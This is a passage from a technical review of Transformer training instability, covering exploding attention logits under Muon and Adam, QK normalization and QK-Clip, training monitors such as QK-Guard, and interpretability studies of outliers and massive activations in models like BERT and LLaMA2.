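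The claim about Adam's updates also has only partial support. Wang and colleagues analyzed a one-layer memory model trained with a simplified Adam without running averages. With some data representations, the update's smallest singular value was at most a quarter of its largest, but with others Adam learned all the items about equally well.

Su's collision argument also requires Muon's collisions to reinforce the weights systematically, which he doesn't show. An update with one direction of strength 10 has the same overall size as an update with 100 directions of strength 1. The second is about 100 times as likely to hit a given existing direction, but each hit has a hundredth of the squared effect. If the directions and signs are random, the average squared change in a singular value is therefore the same for both. Systematic reinforcement could happen if gradients keep pointing in similar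 directions.

*Musec* (2026), a paper on clipping Muon's updates to make training more stable, provides more direct evidence. It reports that spectral norms reached 300 to 400 under Muon in a medium-sized NanoGPT language model at a learning rate of 0.2. The growth affected feed-forward and value matrices as well as queries and keys. MuonClip only partly reduced the norms of the query and key matrices. The others stayed large, as expected, because MuonClip rescales only queries and keys. The experiment confirms that Muon can produce very large spectral norms, but testing Su's claim would require a comparison with Adam.

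*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026), a preliminary report on a new way to limit spectral norms, gives a different explanation. If multiplying a weight matrix by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, then doubling the matrix halves its gradient. Plain gradient descent therefore takes smaller steps as the weights grow, and after t steps their size has increased only like the fourth root of t. Muon discards the size of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink in this way and the weights grow like √t.

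Li calls the assumption a strong idealization. It is especially doubtful for the query and key matrices of a model without QK normalization, because doubling them changes the attention weights and usually the loss. The comparison also leaves out Adam, which largely discards the gradient's size too, so Li's argument can help explain why weights grow under modern optimizers, but not why they would grow more under Muon than under Adam.

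### Models in which Muon caused no explosion

Wang and colleagues checked whether exploding logits had distorted their comparison of optimizers, and found max logits of only 5.6 to 8.4 across the 12 layers of their 160-million-parameter model. The model normalized its queries and keys without learned gains, which fixed their lengths, so the logits could not grow without limit. The result is reassuring for anyone combining Muon with QK normalization, but it is not evidence against Su's explanation.

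The same study suggests that Muon may not be needed for queries and keys. Using Muon for everything gave a loss of 3.565, compared with 3.924 for Adam. Using Adam for the query and key matrices and Muon for the rest gave 3.586, so most of the benefit remained. If this also holds in much larger models, a team could use Adam for the matrices where Muon seems most dangerous, with little increase in loss. This would not remove the risk entirely, since logits can explode under Adam too.

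*MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) provides a test without such built-in protection. The study used either Muon or AdamW to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model whose max logit was already about 4,800. With both optimizers, the final max logit was within 1% of its original value, so Muon does not always make logits grow. However, the lengths of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%, so the inequality gives no reason to expect an explosion here. Because the weights barely moved, the result provides little evidence about training a model from scratch.

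### Why activation norms rise with depth

Activation norms grow over depth for a similar reason that weights grow over training. If h is the residual stream and b is the output of the next block, then:

‖h + b‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · b + ‖b‖²

Adding a block's output b to the residual stream h gives a vector longer than h unless b points sufficiently against h, and a Pre-LN model does not normalize this sum between blocks. Wortsman and colleagues found that the magnitude of the residual stream hardly changed with model size.

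If every block adds an independent vector of the same length to a running sum, later blocks have less influence on the sum's direction. The second vector turns the sum by 45 degrees, but the hundredth turns it by only about 6 degrees. Later blocks have to produce longer outputs to keep their influence. If each of 100 blocks adds a vector at a right angle to the sum and 30% as long, the sum's length grows about 74-fold, compared with tenfold when the vectors are all the same length. This may be why Kim and colleagues saw growth over depth change from linear to exponential during training, though their measurements do not isolate the cause.

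The formula for the normalization after the last block shows why a long residual vector shrinks the gradients. Let x be the input to this layer, with n entries whose mean square is m, and let z be its output. If x has a mean of zero and α contains the learned gains, the gradient with respect to x is:

∇_x = (1/√m) · [α ⊙ ∇_z − (⟨∇_z, α ⊙ x⟩ / (n · m)) · x]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. (Wortsman and colleagues print √m instead of m inside the square brackets, apparently by mistake.) The two factors of x cancel the m in the square brackets, so making x longer does not change the size of that expression, and the gradient scales as 1/√m. If the root mean square of the final residual vector rises from 2 to 200, the gradient that reaches the blocks falls to a hundredth of its size.

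Wortsman and colleagues first found the epsilon problem in measured gradients, then used this derivation to explain it. They call it a "mechanistic explanation", and it describes a causal mechanism inside the network, as the narrow technical sense of the term requires. Their stated aim, however, was to make training more reliable.

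## How later training teams adopted and tested the diagnostics

From 2024 on, several teams limited attention logits from the first training step instead of waiting for a failure. Most of their reports describe the remedy in a sentence or two and cite an earlier paper. Chameleon's developers described an instability they had encountered themselves. By 2026, other researchers were testing whether internal measurements could be used to detect instability before the loss rises.

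### Chameleon and growing norms

*Chameleon* (Chameleon Team, 2024), from Meta, describes a model that turns images into tokens and processes them with the same weights as text. With a standard language-model design, activation norms grew slowly and training diverged in the middle or late stages. The team traced this to softmax, whose output stays the same when a constant is added to all its inputs. Text and image tokens differ in how predictable they are, and because they share weights, the norms of each kind rise slightly in competition with the other. This does no harm until the values leave the range in which BF16 is precise.

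The team plotted the output norm of the last layer during training. Uncontrolled growth in this norm correlated strongly with later divergence, although the loss could look normal for the first 20% to 30% of the run.

Chameleon uses QK normalization, which its developers credit to the ViT-22B report and the small-model study. A 7-billion-parameter version without it diverged after about 20% of an epoch. The developers also added z-loss for the output softmax, and in the 34-billion-parameter model they moved each block's normalization to its output, as in Swin. A model trained without image generation did not diverge. That supports the idea of competition between text and images, although dropping image generation also makes the task easier.

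### Whom the teams credit

Google's *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) used a tanh to cap attention logits at 50 and output logits at 30. *Gemma 3* (Gemma Team, 2025) replaced the cap on attention logits with QK normalization. Neither report plots attention logits during training, so outsiders can't tell whether a measurement prompted the change.

The OLMo Team (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that their previous model had suffered loss spikes and a slowly rising gradient norm. To compare designs, they counted the steps at which the loss or gradient norm was at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. They added QK normalization and z-loss, normalized the outputs of blocks, removed repetitive text from the data and lowered AdamW's epsilon from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Together, these changes made the finished model train much more smoothly.

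| Model | Remedy for attention logits | Credited source |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (2024) | QK normalization | ViT-22B report, small-model study |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Soft-capping | Bello and colleagues (2016) |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | QK normalization | ViT-22B report |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | QK normalization | ViT-22B report, small-model study, Chameleon |
| Qwen3 (2025) | QK normalization | ViT-22B report |
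| GLM-4.5 (2025) | QK normalization | Henry and colleagues (2020) |
| Kumo Tabular (2026) | QK normalization without learned gains | None |

Judged by their stated aims, none of the credited papers is interpretability research. Most teams cite the ViT-22B report for query-key normalization, although its developers took the method from an unpublished study by Gilmer and colleagues. GLM-4.5's developers used this normalization while training with Muon, the optimizer that had caused instability at Moonshot. Moonshot could not use the normalization in K2 because of the model's attention design.

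### When the gains grow instead

Logits can keep growing even with QK normalization. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* describes models with 27 to 214 million parameters, trained mostly with Muon. The developers added QK normalization after attention scales grew too much in longer runs, but their first version still multiplied the normalized vectors by a learned gain for queries, another for keys and a separate scale for each query entry. If all three double, the logits grow eightfold, and the normalization can't prevent this because the factors are applied after it.

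The paper compares two development runs. In the run without QK normalization, the gradient and loss jumped after the product of the largest singular values of the query and key matrices grew. In the run with QK normalization, the learned factors kept growing in the first layer of the Transformer that compares table rows, and the gradient norm rose only later. The loss stayed almost flat while the factors grew, so a team that watched only the loss would have considered this run healthy.

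The developers then removed the gains and the extra query scale, leaving one learned coefficient per head, which weight decay pulls toward zero. Their training runs were stable with this design, but in regression models trained in BF16, the average coefficient in that first layer grew to about 30 times its value in FP16, and predictions got worse. The team therefore used FP16 for the first stage of training these models.

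The paper also proposes a reason for the growth. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length one has a length of about 0.1, because the vectors partly cancel. A head that attends to a single token passes on that token's value vector at full length. Concentrated attention can therefore add a longer vector to the residual stream, and if this reduces the loss, training will favor still larger logits. Growing attention logits would then increase activation norms, although the two problems are otherwise largely separate in a Pre-LN model.

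To break this loop, the developers tried normalizing the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. The runs became stable, which is consistent with the explanation, but normalization could have helped for other reasons. They dropped the change because it lowered accuracy in short tests.

### Faults that start outside attention

Large attention logits can also result from errors elsewhere in the network. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced a known collapse in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They used fused attention that keeps its running totals in BF16 instead of the usual 32-bit precision. All six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps. With 32-bit totals, neither of two runs had collapsed by step 4,900.

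To find where the damage occurred, the researchers computed every gradient twice, once with faulty arithmetic and once with accurate arithmetic. They then used the accurate gradients for one part of the network and the faulty ones for the rest. Correcting only the gradients for the query and key weights prevented collapse in all eight runs, across four model designs. When they corrected only those for the feed-forward weights, seven of eight runs collapsed.

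Xie and colleagues next changed where they introduced the error, by rounding the gradients of only the feed-forward or value weights to four bits. All four runs collapsed, each after the spectral norm of the query matrix grew out of control. None of the four matching runs with QK normalization collapsed. A team that finds exploding attention logits therefore can't assume that the original error is in attention.

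Errors did this kind of damage only when they consistently had the same direction. In one test, the researchers injected errors into the gradients, matching the size of those that occur naturally, and all five runs collapsed. When they randomly changed the signs of the errors but kept their size, none of the four runs collapsed. Errors with a constant sign add up in proportion to the number of steps, while errors with random signs mostly cancel.

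Su's explanation of why logits explode under Muon requires updates to reinforce directions that the weights already stretch. In a further experiment relevant to this, Xie and colleagues removed the part of each update that lay along the three strongest directions of the current query and key matrices. They then scaled up the rest to keep the update the same size. The largest singular value of the query matrix stayed between 11 and 15 in all four runs, and none of the runs collapsed.

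When they removed an equal amount from other directions instead, it reached 237 to 491. This is good evidence that reinforcing existing directions drives the growth, as Su had assumed. But these runs used AdamW with deliberately introduced faults, so they don't explain why Muon would be worse than Adam.

### An alarm that switches on QK normalization

The same researchers built an automatic safeguard called QK-Guard:

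1. Every 50 to 200 steps, it runs the model on four fixed sequences of validation text.
2. For each query in a layer, it finds the largest attention logit.
3. It averages these values over all queries, heads and sequences in the layer.
4. When any layer's average first exceeds 30, it permanently switches on QK normalization without learned gains.

They rejected the spectral norm of the query matrix as a trigger because healthy and failing runs had overlapping values. In models with rotary position embeddings, a run could collapse while this norm stayed flat.

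In six pairs of runs with rotary embeddings, all the unguarded models collapsed and none of the guarded ones did. In a replay of an earlier run, the average crossed 30 at least 1,500 steps before the collapse, while the loss was still normal. The threshold of 30 came from a different GPT-2 design, and the researchers did not adjust it for these runs.

They also compared several responses to the same warning sign. Shrinking the queries and keys, much as QK-Clip does, rescued both runs. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth failed, as did returning to a checkpoint, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimizer, a more thorough version of PaLM's workaround. The checkpoints were saved after the growth had begun, so an earlier one might have worked.

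Capping the logits at 30 with a tanh also prevented collapse, but only if the gradient passed through the tanh. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the cap shrinking the gradient for large logits, which in this case slowed the logits' growth. Su had found that raw dot products could keep growing despite a cap, so soft-capping may protect a model from only some causes of growth.

These experiments used small models without weight decay, and most had deliberately faulty arithmetic. In one comparison without a fault, the average still crossed 30, but the unguarded model did not collapse. The false alarm did little harm, since the guarded model's final loss was within a few hundredths of that of a model that had used QK normalization from the start.

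### Watching the weights instead of the logits

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, think large training runs need a different diagnostic. They consider it unacceptable to modify fused attention, or to repeat its computation, just to read the max logit. Their objection seems too strong, since K2's developers recorded the max logit throughout training and MagiAttention's developers measured only a small slowdown.

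Their own monitor uses only the weights. Attention logits depend on the query and key matrices through the product W_qW_kᵀ, so the researchers measure how much this product has changed over a window of 500 steps:

ΔF = ΔW_q W_kᵀ + W_q ΔW_kᵀ + ΔW_q ΔW_kᵀ

They then calculate how many directions the change effectively covers:

S = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

Here each p is one squared singular value of the change, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. S is 64 for a change spread evenly over 64 directions and 1 for a change in only one direction. Arithmetic errors that are always in the same direction should therefore lower S.

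Huang and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. They reduced the precision of numbers in the backward pass of attention. In the harshest setting, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and accuracy on a common-sense sentence-completion test were still improving, but S was already about 13% below its value in a healthy run. The same measure applied to the weights themselves had dropped only 3%, because their initial values still dominated.

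A second monitor measures how evenly the model spreads its choices among experts. Its reading had changed by less than 0.6% at that point, which correctly suggested that the fault was in attention. The loss alone can't show where a fault is.

The warning is less useful than a lead of 4,000 steps suggests, because the researchers recognized it by comparing the run with a matching healthy run. A team training one very large model has no such run for comparison, and healthy updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. In the mildest setting, S was 9.9% below the healthy run at step 35,000, but the paper reports no rise in the loss, so the lower S might be an early warning or a harmless difference. The main comparisons are with the loss and gradient norm, so they don't show whether the max logit would have given an earlier or later warning.

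### A monitor derived from finished models

In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, Lee (2026) arrived at a training monitor by looking for regularities in trained language models. Lee's stated aim is to help explain what attention computes, so the paper counts as interpretability research under the definition used here. Lee does not give a safety motive.

The monitor measures whether a few keys in a head are much longer than the rest. For L keys, k₁ to k_L, it is:

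μ_K = L · (largest ‖k_j‖²) / (‖k₁‖² + … + ‖k_L‖²)

If all keys have the same length, μ_K is 1. If one key is long and the others are near zero length, μ_K approaches L. Across 5,888 heads in 16 models, Lee found an average μ_K of 1.5. About 99.8% of heads were at or below 5, the paper's suggested alarm threshold. The highest value, 26, was in OPT-350m, whose model family had documented training instabilities.

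One outlier is weak evidence that the index detects instability. All 16 models had finished training, and Lee leaves testing the index during training to future work. Randomly initialized models also have an index of about 1.5, so a normal index doesn't show that a head has learned anything.

The formula has a more basic problem, because it compares keys only with one another. If every key becomes 100 times longer, μ_K stays the same, but the attention logits become 100 times larger. Wortsman and colleagues had found that attention logits grow because vectors get longer, so μ_K could miss the failure that ViT-22B's developers encountered. It may still detect heads that concentrate attention on one or two positions, but it can't replace the max logit.

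### How high is too high?

Training teams and researchers have reported very different danger levels for attention logits. A result from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes it harder to choose a single threshold. When Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) fine-tuned this finished model in *Muon-RT*, its maximum logit of about 4,800 hardly changed.

| Level | Quantity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Attention logits in an 8-billion-parameter vision model (ViT-22B report) | The loss diverged |
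| 10,000 | Max logit of the first block at step 2,000 (Wortsman and colleagues) | Every run above this level diverged |
| About 4,800 | Max logit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Das and colleagues) | Fine-tuning remained stable |
| 1,000 | Max logit of a 53-billion-parameter model (Kimi team) | The team developed QK-Clip; they report no failure of this run |
| About 120 | Peak max logit in Moonlight (Liu and colleagues) | It fell without intervention |
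| 30 | Highest layer average of each query's largest logit (Xie and colleagues) | Faulty runs collapsed; one fault-free run crossed it safely |

Some of this variation could come from different definitions of a logit. Leaving out the division by √d makes logits 8 times larger in a 64-dimensional head and about 11 times larger in a 128-dimensional one. Wortsman and colleagues, the Kimi team, and Xie and colleagues all include the division. The ViT-22B report does not separately define the logits it plots, but its attention formula divides before the softmax, so the figure of 50,000 probably includes the division. If it does not, the comparable number for a 128-dimensional head would be about 4,400, still far above the Kimi level. The same correction would reduce Qwen's 4,800 to about 420.

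The timing of the measurements matters more when comparing the reported attention logits. "Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" reported how high the logits rose in a run that failed. Wortsman and colleagues found a level early in training that separated failing runs from successful ones, and the Kimi team reported the level that worried them. These reports can all be correct, because a model whose logits reach 50,000 before it fails must first pass 1,000.

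QK-Guard's threshold of 30 can't be compared directly with K2's clipping threshold of 100, because QK-Guard averages the largest logit of each query across a layer, while K2 uses the maximum. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, and 1% of the queries in one head have a largest logit of 1,000. If the largest logit is 5 for all other queries, the layer's max logit is 1,000, but its average is only about 5.8. QK-Guard would miss this kind of concentrated growth, and the Kimi team had found that logits explode in only a few heads per layer.

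Part of Qwen's high max logit may be a harmless offset. Qwen2.5 models add a fixed vector, called a bias, to every key. Without position encoding, this would add the same amount to all of a query's logits, which wouldn't change the softmax output. Rotary position embeddings prevent an exact cancellation, but the offset could still account for much of the 4,800, just as a shared offset accounted for much of the size of CogView's logits. Qwen3's developers removed these biases when they added QK normalization.

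Fine-tuning is also a mild test, since it barely changed the query and key weights. Still, the model's stability shows that a model can work with a max logit in the thousands. If a team applied K2's threshold to a head at 4,800, QK-Clip would divide all the head's logits by 48 in one step, which could disrupt attention patterns that the finished model relies on.

In the same study, QK-Clip had mixed effects on accuracy. With a version of Muon that keeps no running average of gradients, it raised accuracy on a tool-use task from 69.1% to 73.2%. With the researchers' own optimizer, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 66.0%, or to 67.3% when they also clipped the slowly updated copy of the model that served as its teacher. A high max logit is therefore not enough reason to expect clipping to improve a finished model.

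Growth is usually more informative than the level. In one of the faulty GPT-2 runs, QK-Guard's average rose from 17.9 to 306 in 50 steps, so thresholds of 20, 30, 50 and 100 all triggered at the same reading. Qwen's much higher max logit stayed almost constant. An alarm based on both level and growth would distinguish these cases, though it would need frequent readings to catch such a fast rise.

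The right alarm level also depends on how the team will respond. QK-Clip hardly changes a head that is just above the threshold, so K2's developers could reasonably act at 100. Stopping a large run is much more disruptive, and if Moonlight's developers had done so at 100, they would have stopped a model whose logits later fell without intervention.

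## What interpretability researchers measured in trained models

Interpretability researchers measured attention entropy in 2019, nearly four years before the Apple team linked its collapse to diverging training runs. In 2021, interpretability researchers also found abnormally large values at fixed positions in language models. These dates are the best argument that interpretability researchers discovered the instabilities first. The argument combines three claims that need separate tests: that these researchers saw large activations before training teams did, that they linked those activations to unstable training, and that a training team used a fix they had proposed.

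### Attention entropy in BERT

BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied which linguistic features it had learned. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through the trained BERT-base model and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads.

"What Does BERT Look At?" reports the average entropy of each head's attention, a quantity that Zhai and colleagues later plotted during training. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention widely and typically gave no single word more than 10%. But in layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of a text. This token occurs twice in a passage of about 128 tokens, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly.

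Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator token when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and it mostly attends to the separator when the word is not a noun. To check this explanation, they calculated how strongly BERT's loss depends on each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, the loss depended little on attention to the separator.

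A head's weights must add up to one, so how can it do nothing? Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply. A head's output for one token is:

y = α₁ f(x₁) + α₂ f(x₂) + …

Each α is an attention weight, and f(x) is a token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. In the BERT head with the greatest variation, the lengths of these vectors ranged from about 1 to 13. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 12. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

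Kumo Tabular's developers later proposed that concentrated attention lengthens the residual stream during training, because a single value vector passes through at full length. In BERT, the tokens that attract the most attention tend to have short vectors, which would weaken that effect, so low entropy in a head can be harmless. Kobayashi and colleagues wanted to explain how trained Transformers work, while Clark and colleagues had a linguistic question, and neither group reports a failing training run.

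### The first sightings of large activations

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for dimensions of BERT's activation vectors where the normalization's learned gain and bias were both far from average, usually by at least three standard deviations in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two of these outlier dimensions out of 768. Setting their 48 parameters to zero raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it only to 2.31. The researchers used this kind of deletion to analyze models rather than to shrink them, and they warned that an attacker could use it to damage a model by changing very few weights.

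Unlike Clark and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues tracked a model during training. They found no public checkpoints from BERT's training, so they trained an 8-layer version and saved it every 2,000 steps. The normalization parameters began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall, and by the end one of the 512 dimensions was an outlier. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore regard outliers as a normal result of training and suggest that starting a model with some might speed up learning, whereas CogView's developers had added normalization to contain large values.

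*BERT Busters* and the CogView report both appeared in May 2021. Kovaleva and colleagues believed they were the first to establish such outliers and their importance, though they mention an independent study by Luo and colleagues with a similar finding. These outliers differed from the activation overflow that CogView's developers saw in their original Pre-LN design, which did not limit the length of the vectors. BERT normalizes the sum after each block, so its learned gains and biases limit that length.

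In November 2021, Swin Transformer V2's developers plotted the growth of activation amplitudes across layers. By May 2023, interpretability researchers had found that the length of the residual vector in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. They studied finished models and wanted to know why a model would learn such growth. When a reader pointed them to academic work on norms that grow during training, one of them replied that growth during training and growth across layers were probably unrelated.

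Two better-known interpretability studies also came after the ViT-22B report. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, investigates why outliers stay at fixed positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines individual activations thousands of times larger than the rest. The table lists these works in order alongside the training reports.

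| Date | Work | What the researchers measured | Main result | Failing run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Clark and colleagues | Attention weights and entropy in BERT-base | Over half of attention in layers 6–10 goes to the separator | No |
| April 2020 | Kobayashi and colleagues | Lengths of the vectors that attention adds up | Correlation of −0.69 with the separator's attention weight | No |
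| May 2021 | Kovaleva and colleagues | Normalization gains and biases | Zeroing 48 parameters nearly doubles BERT-base's loss | No |
| May 2021 | CogView | Layer outputs and attention scores | Outputs of up to 100,000 | Yes |
| November 2021 | Swin Transformer V2 | Activation amplitude in each layer | Ratio of 10,000 between layers | Yes |
| February 2023 | ViT-22B | Attention logits | Above 50,000 | Yes |
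| March 2023 | Elhage and colleagues | Outliers in the residual stream | 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer | No |
| By May 2023 | Study of GPT-2 XL | Length of the residual vector | Growth of 4.5% per layer | No |
| February 2024 | Sun and colleagues | Single activations | 2,622, against a median of 0.2 | No |

The first claim therefore fails for activations that grow out of control, and for growth over depth. Interpretability researchers have a good case for outliers in language models that train normally. The 2020 study by Merrill and colleagues, which was partly interpretability research, preceded all the reports of large activations, but it measured the growth of weights.

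### Why outliers stay at fixed positions

Elhage and colleagues started from a mathematical theory in which no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices, so rotating all the vectors and adjusting the matrices to match gives the same model. A large feature should therefore be spread over many coordinates. But Tim Dettmers, who works on running language models in low precision, had shown that certain coordinates were up to 20 times larger than any others.

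The Anthropic team found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. To avoid relying on an arbitrary cutoff, they also measured kurtosis, which is large when a few entries of a vector are far from the rest:

kurtosis = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x − x̄)²)²

Here x is one entry and x̄ is the mean. A vector that points in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and the model's vectors had much higher values. The team then tested possible causes:

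1. They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all coordinates alike. The outliers remained.
2. They rotated the residual stream of this model. Its loss hardly changed, so the finished model did not depend on how rounding affects particular coordinates.
3. They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Kurtosis in the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3, and the loss stayed about the same.

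Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that the most likely remaining cause of the special coordinates was the Adam optimizer, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats coordinates as special. A later experiment supports this conclusion, since a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent developed no special coordinates.

Like the later debate about Muon, this result concerns how an optimizer shapes a network. However, kurtosis would not have revealed runaway activation norms. It describes how a vector's length is distributed over its coordinates, which was not the problem in CogView. If every activation becomes 100 times larger, the numerator and denominator of the kurtosis both grow by a factor of 100 million, so the kurtosis stays the same. Rotating the vector changes its kurtosis without changing its length.

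### Huge activations with ordinary logits

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a short text met this definition. They occurred only at the first token and at the first period or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-70B, some exceeded 15,000.

Massive activations appear abruptly as depth increases. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also differ from the outliers Dettmers described. By his definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions, none of which contains a massive activation.

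The researchers then set the massive activations in the trained model to zero, and accuracy on several question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they set the activations to their average values instead. The model evidently needs these activations but uses them as constants that do not depend on the text.

Tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention in later layers, although their attention logits are small. Averaged over the heads in a layer, their logits are slightly positive, while many of the others are negative. Softmax responds only to the difference. If one token has a logit of 1 and 100 others have −6, the first gets about 92% of the attention. A max-logit monitor would report a harmless 1. (An average over heads could still hide a few heads with very large logits.)

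Normalization explains how a model can have activations in the thousands and still produce ordinary attention logits. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,600 and the rest around 0.2. Its root mean square is about 41, so after normalization the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.005. The attention block receives a vector of standard length that points almost exactly along one coordinate, and turns it into nearly the same key each time.

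Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single entry in the input of one feed-forward network. Once this entry is far enough from zero, the network's output grows roughly with its square, so doubling the entry roughly quadruples the output. This explains how a trained network produces massive activations, but not how training arrives at the weights responsible or whether that process can become unstable.

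### From idle heads to growing logits

Research on compressing models provides the best link between the BERT studies and rising attention logits. In *Quantizable Transformers* (June 2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort tried to store a network's numbers as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If activations range from −735 to 735, the values those integers can represent are almost 6 apart, and most ordinary activations round to zero.

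The three Qualcomm researchers explain the outliers with an argument that starts from Clark and colleagues' idle heads:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts nearly all its attention on uninformative tokens with small value vectors.
2. All other tokens should then get an attention weight of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, and each further reduction needs a larger gap between logits. A weight of 0.001 takes a gap of about 7, and a weight of 0.000001 takes about 14.
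3. Because normalization shrinks large inputs, the previous layer has to produce very large activations to create that gap.
4. A small gradient always remains, so the outliers keep growing as training continues.

They tested this by letting the softmax reach zero:

clipped softmax = clip( (ζ − γ) · softmax(z) + γ, 0, 1 )

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and no longer passes on a gradient. In BERT-base, the largest activations in the attention output fell from an average of 735 to about 20, and the model predicted text slightly better than before. In OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, the same change made predictions worse, which the researchers could not explain. A learned gate that can switch off a head's output worked in both models and reduced OPT's largest activations from 340 to about 9.

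This is a plausible reason for logits to rise during training, but it does not explain the ViT-22B failure, and the unmodified models in the Qualcomm experiments trained normally. A need for exact zeros also can't be the only cause of logit growth, because Wortsman and colleagues still saw logits grow when they tested squared ReLU, which gives exact zeros to all negative scores. The stated aim of the Qualcomm study was compression, though it drew on interpretability research.

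According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), other investigators had found that massive activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest FP16 number, which produced infinite values and invalid gradients during fine-tuning. Gemma 3 uses QK normalization, which limits attention logits but not the residual stream. The failure depended on the number format, much like the one CogView's developers had encountered four years earlier.

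### Following norms through checkpoints

Conjecture, an AI safety company, first described the activations and weights of finished GPT-2 models in *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*. Researchers can't tell from a finished model when these values grew. Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, made this easier to study because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training. By May 2023, Conjecture had extended its work to Pythia in *Basic facts about language models during training*, aiming to constrain theories about the circuits inside such models.

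The Conjecture researchers plotted the largest absolute value in the residual stream every 1,000 steps. This value rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Outliers were far less extreme in the gradients than in the activations, so the researchers concluded that large activations come from many small updates rather than a few huge ones. Xie and colleagues later showed similar accumulation in their faulty GPT-2 runs.

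Conjecture considered whether the outliers were a product of numerical instability or whether training had created them for some function. The values fell back to nearly normal in the last few layers, which the researchers took as a sign of function. This is the earliest mention of instability among these interpretability studies. However, Conjecture was examining instability as a possible cause of the outliers, whereas training teams feared that large values would make training unstable.

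Conjecture also saw the weights of the feed-forward networks grow and then shrink. The researchers suggest that weight decay reduces the weights once the model has learned good representations. Su later gave a similar explanation for the falling max logit in Kimi K2. In Pythia, however, the learning rate also falls during training, which could contribute to the decline. Every Pythia model in the study completed training, so the curves show growth only in successful runs.

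In *PolyPythias* (2025), the most relevant newer checkpoint study, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each. Including the original runs, they had 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. They use "stability" to mean how little the results vary between seeds, which is a broader question than whether a run diverges. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to see when linguistic information appeared, so the study combines training research with interpretability.

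Only two of the 50 runs had loss spikes, both at 410 million parameters. None of the 40 smaller runs did. The two runs with spikes were also the only ones whose final accuracy on at least one test was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

Van der Wal and colleagues report that statistics of the weights contain early signals of instability. This is the clearest case of researchers using checkpoints to look for a warning before training goes wrong. But they had only two unstable runs, too few to tell how often such a signal would give a false alarm. The signals also concern loss spikes in small models rather than rising attention logits, and the paper appeared in March 2025, two years after the ViT-22B report.

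Interpretability researchers studied instability only after training teams had linked large activations and attention logits to failing runs. One likely reason is that public checkpoints normally come from successful runs, and few people outside a training team see the runs it abandons.

### Proposed fixes

Some of this research led to proposals for changing how models train. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head an extra learned key and value that do not depend on the text, which the head can use as its constant. Models trained this way no longer developed massive activations. Conjecture's *Addendum* explored whether new models could start from weights distributed like those of a trained model. Neither proposal was intended to stop training runs from diverging.

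The third claim does not hold for ViT-22B, Chameleon, Gemma, OLMo 2 and Kimi K2, because the remedies in their reports came from outside interpretability research. QK normalization first appeared in a translation study, and QK-Clip in Moonshot's own work on Muon. The ViT-22B report came out a year before Sun and colleagues published their extra key and value in February 2024.

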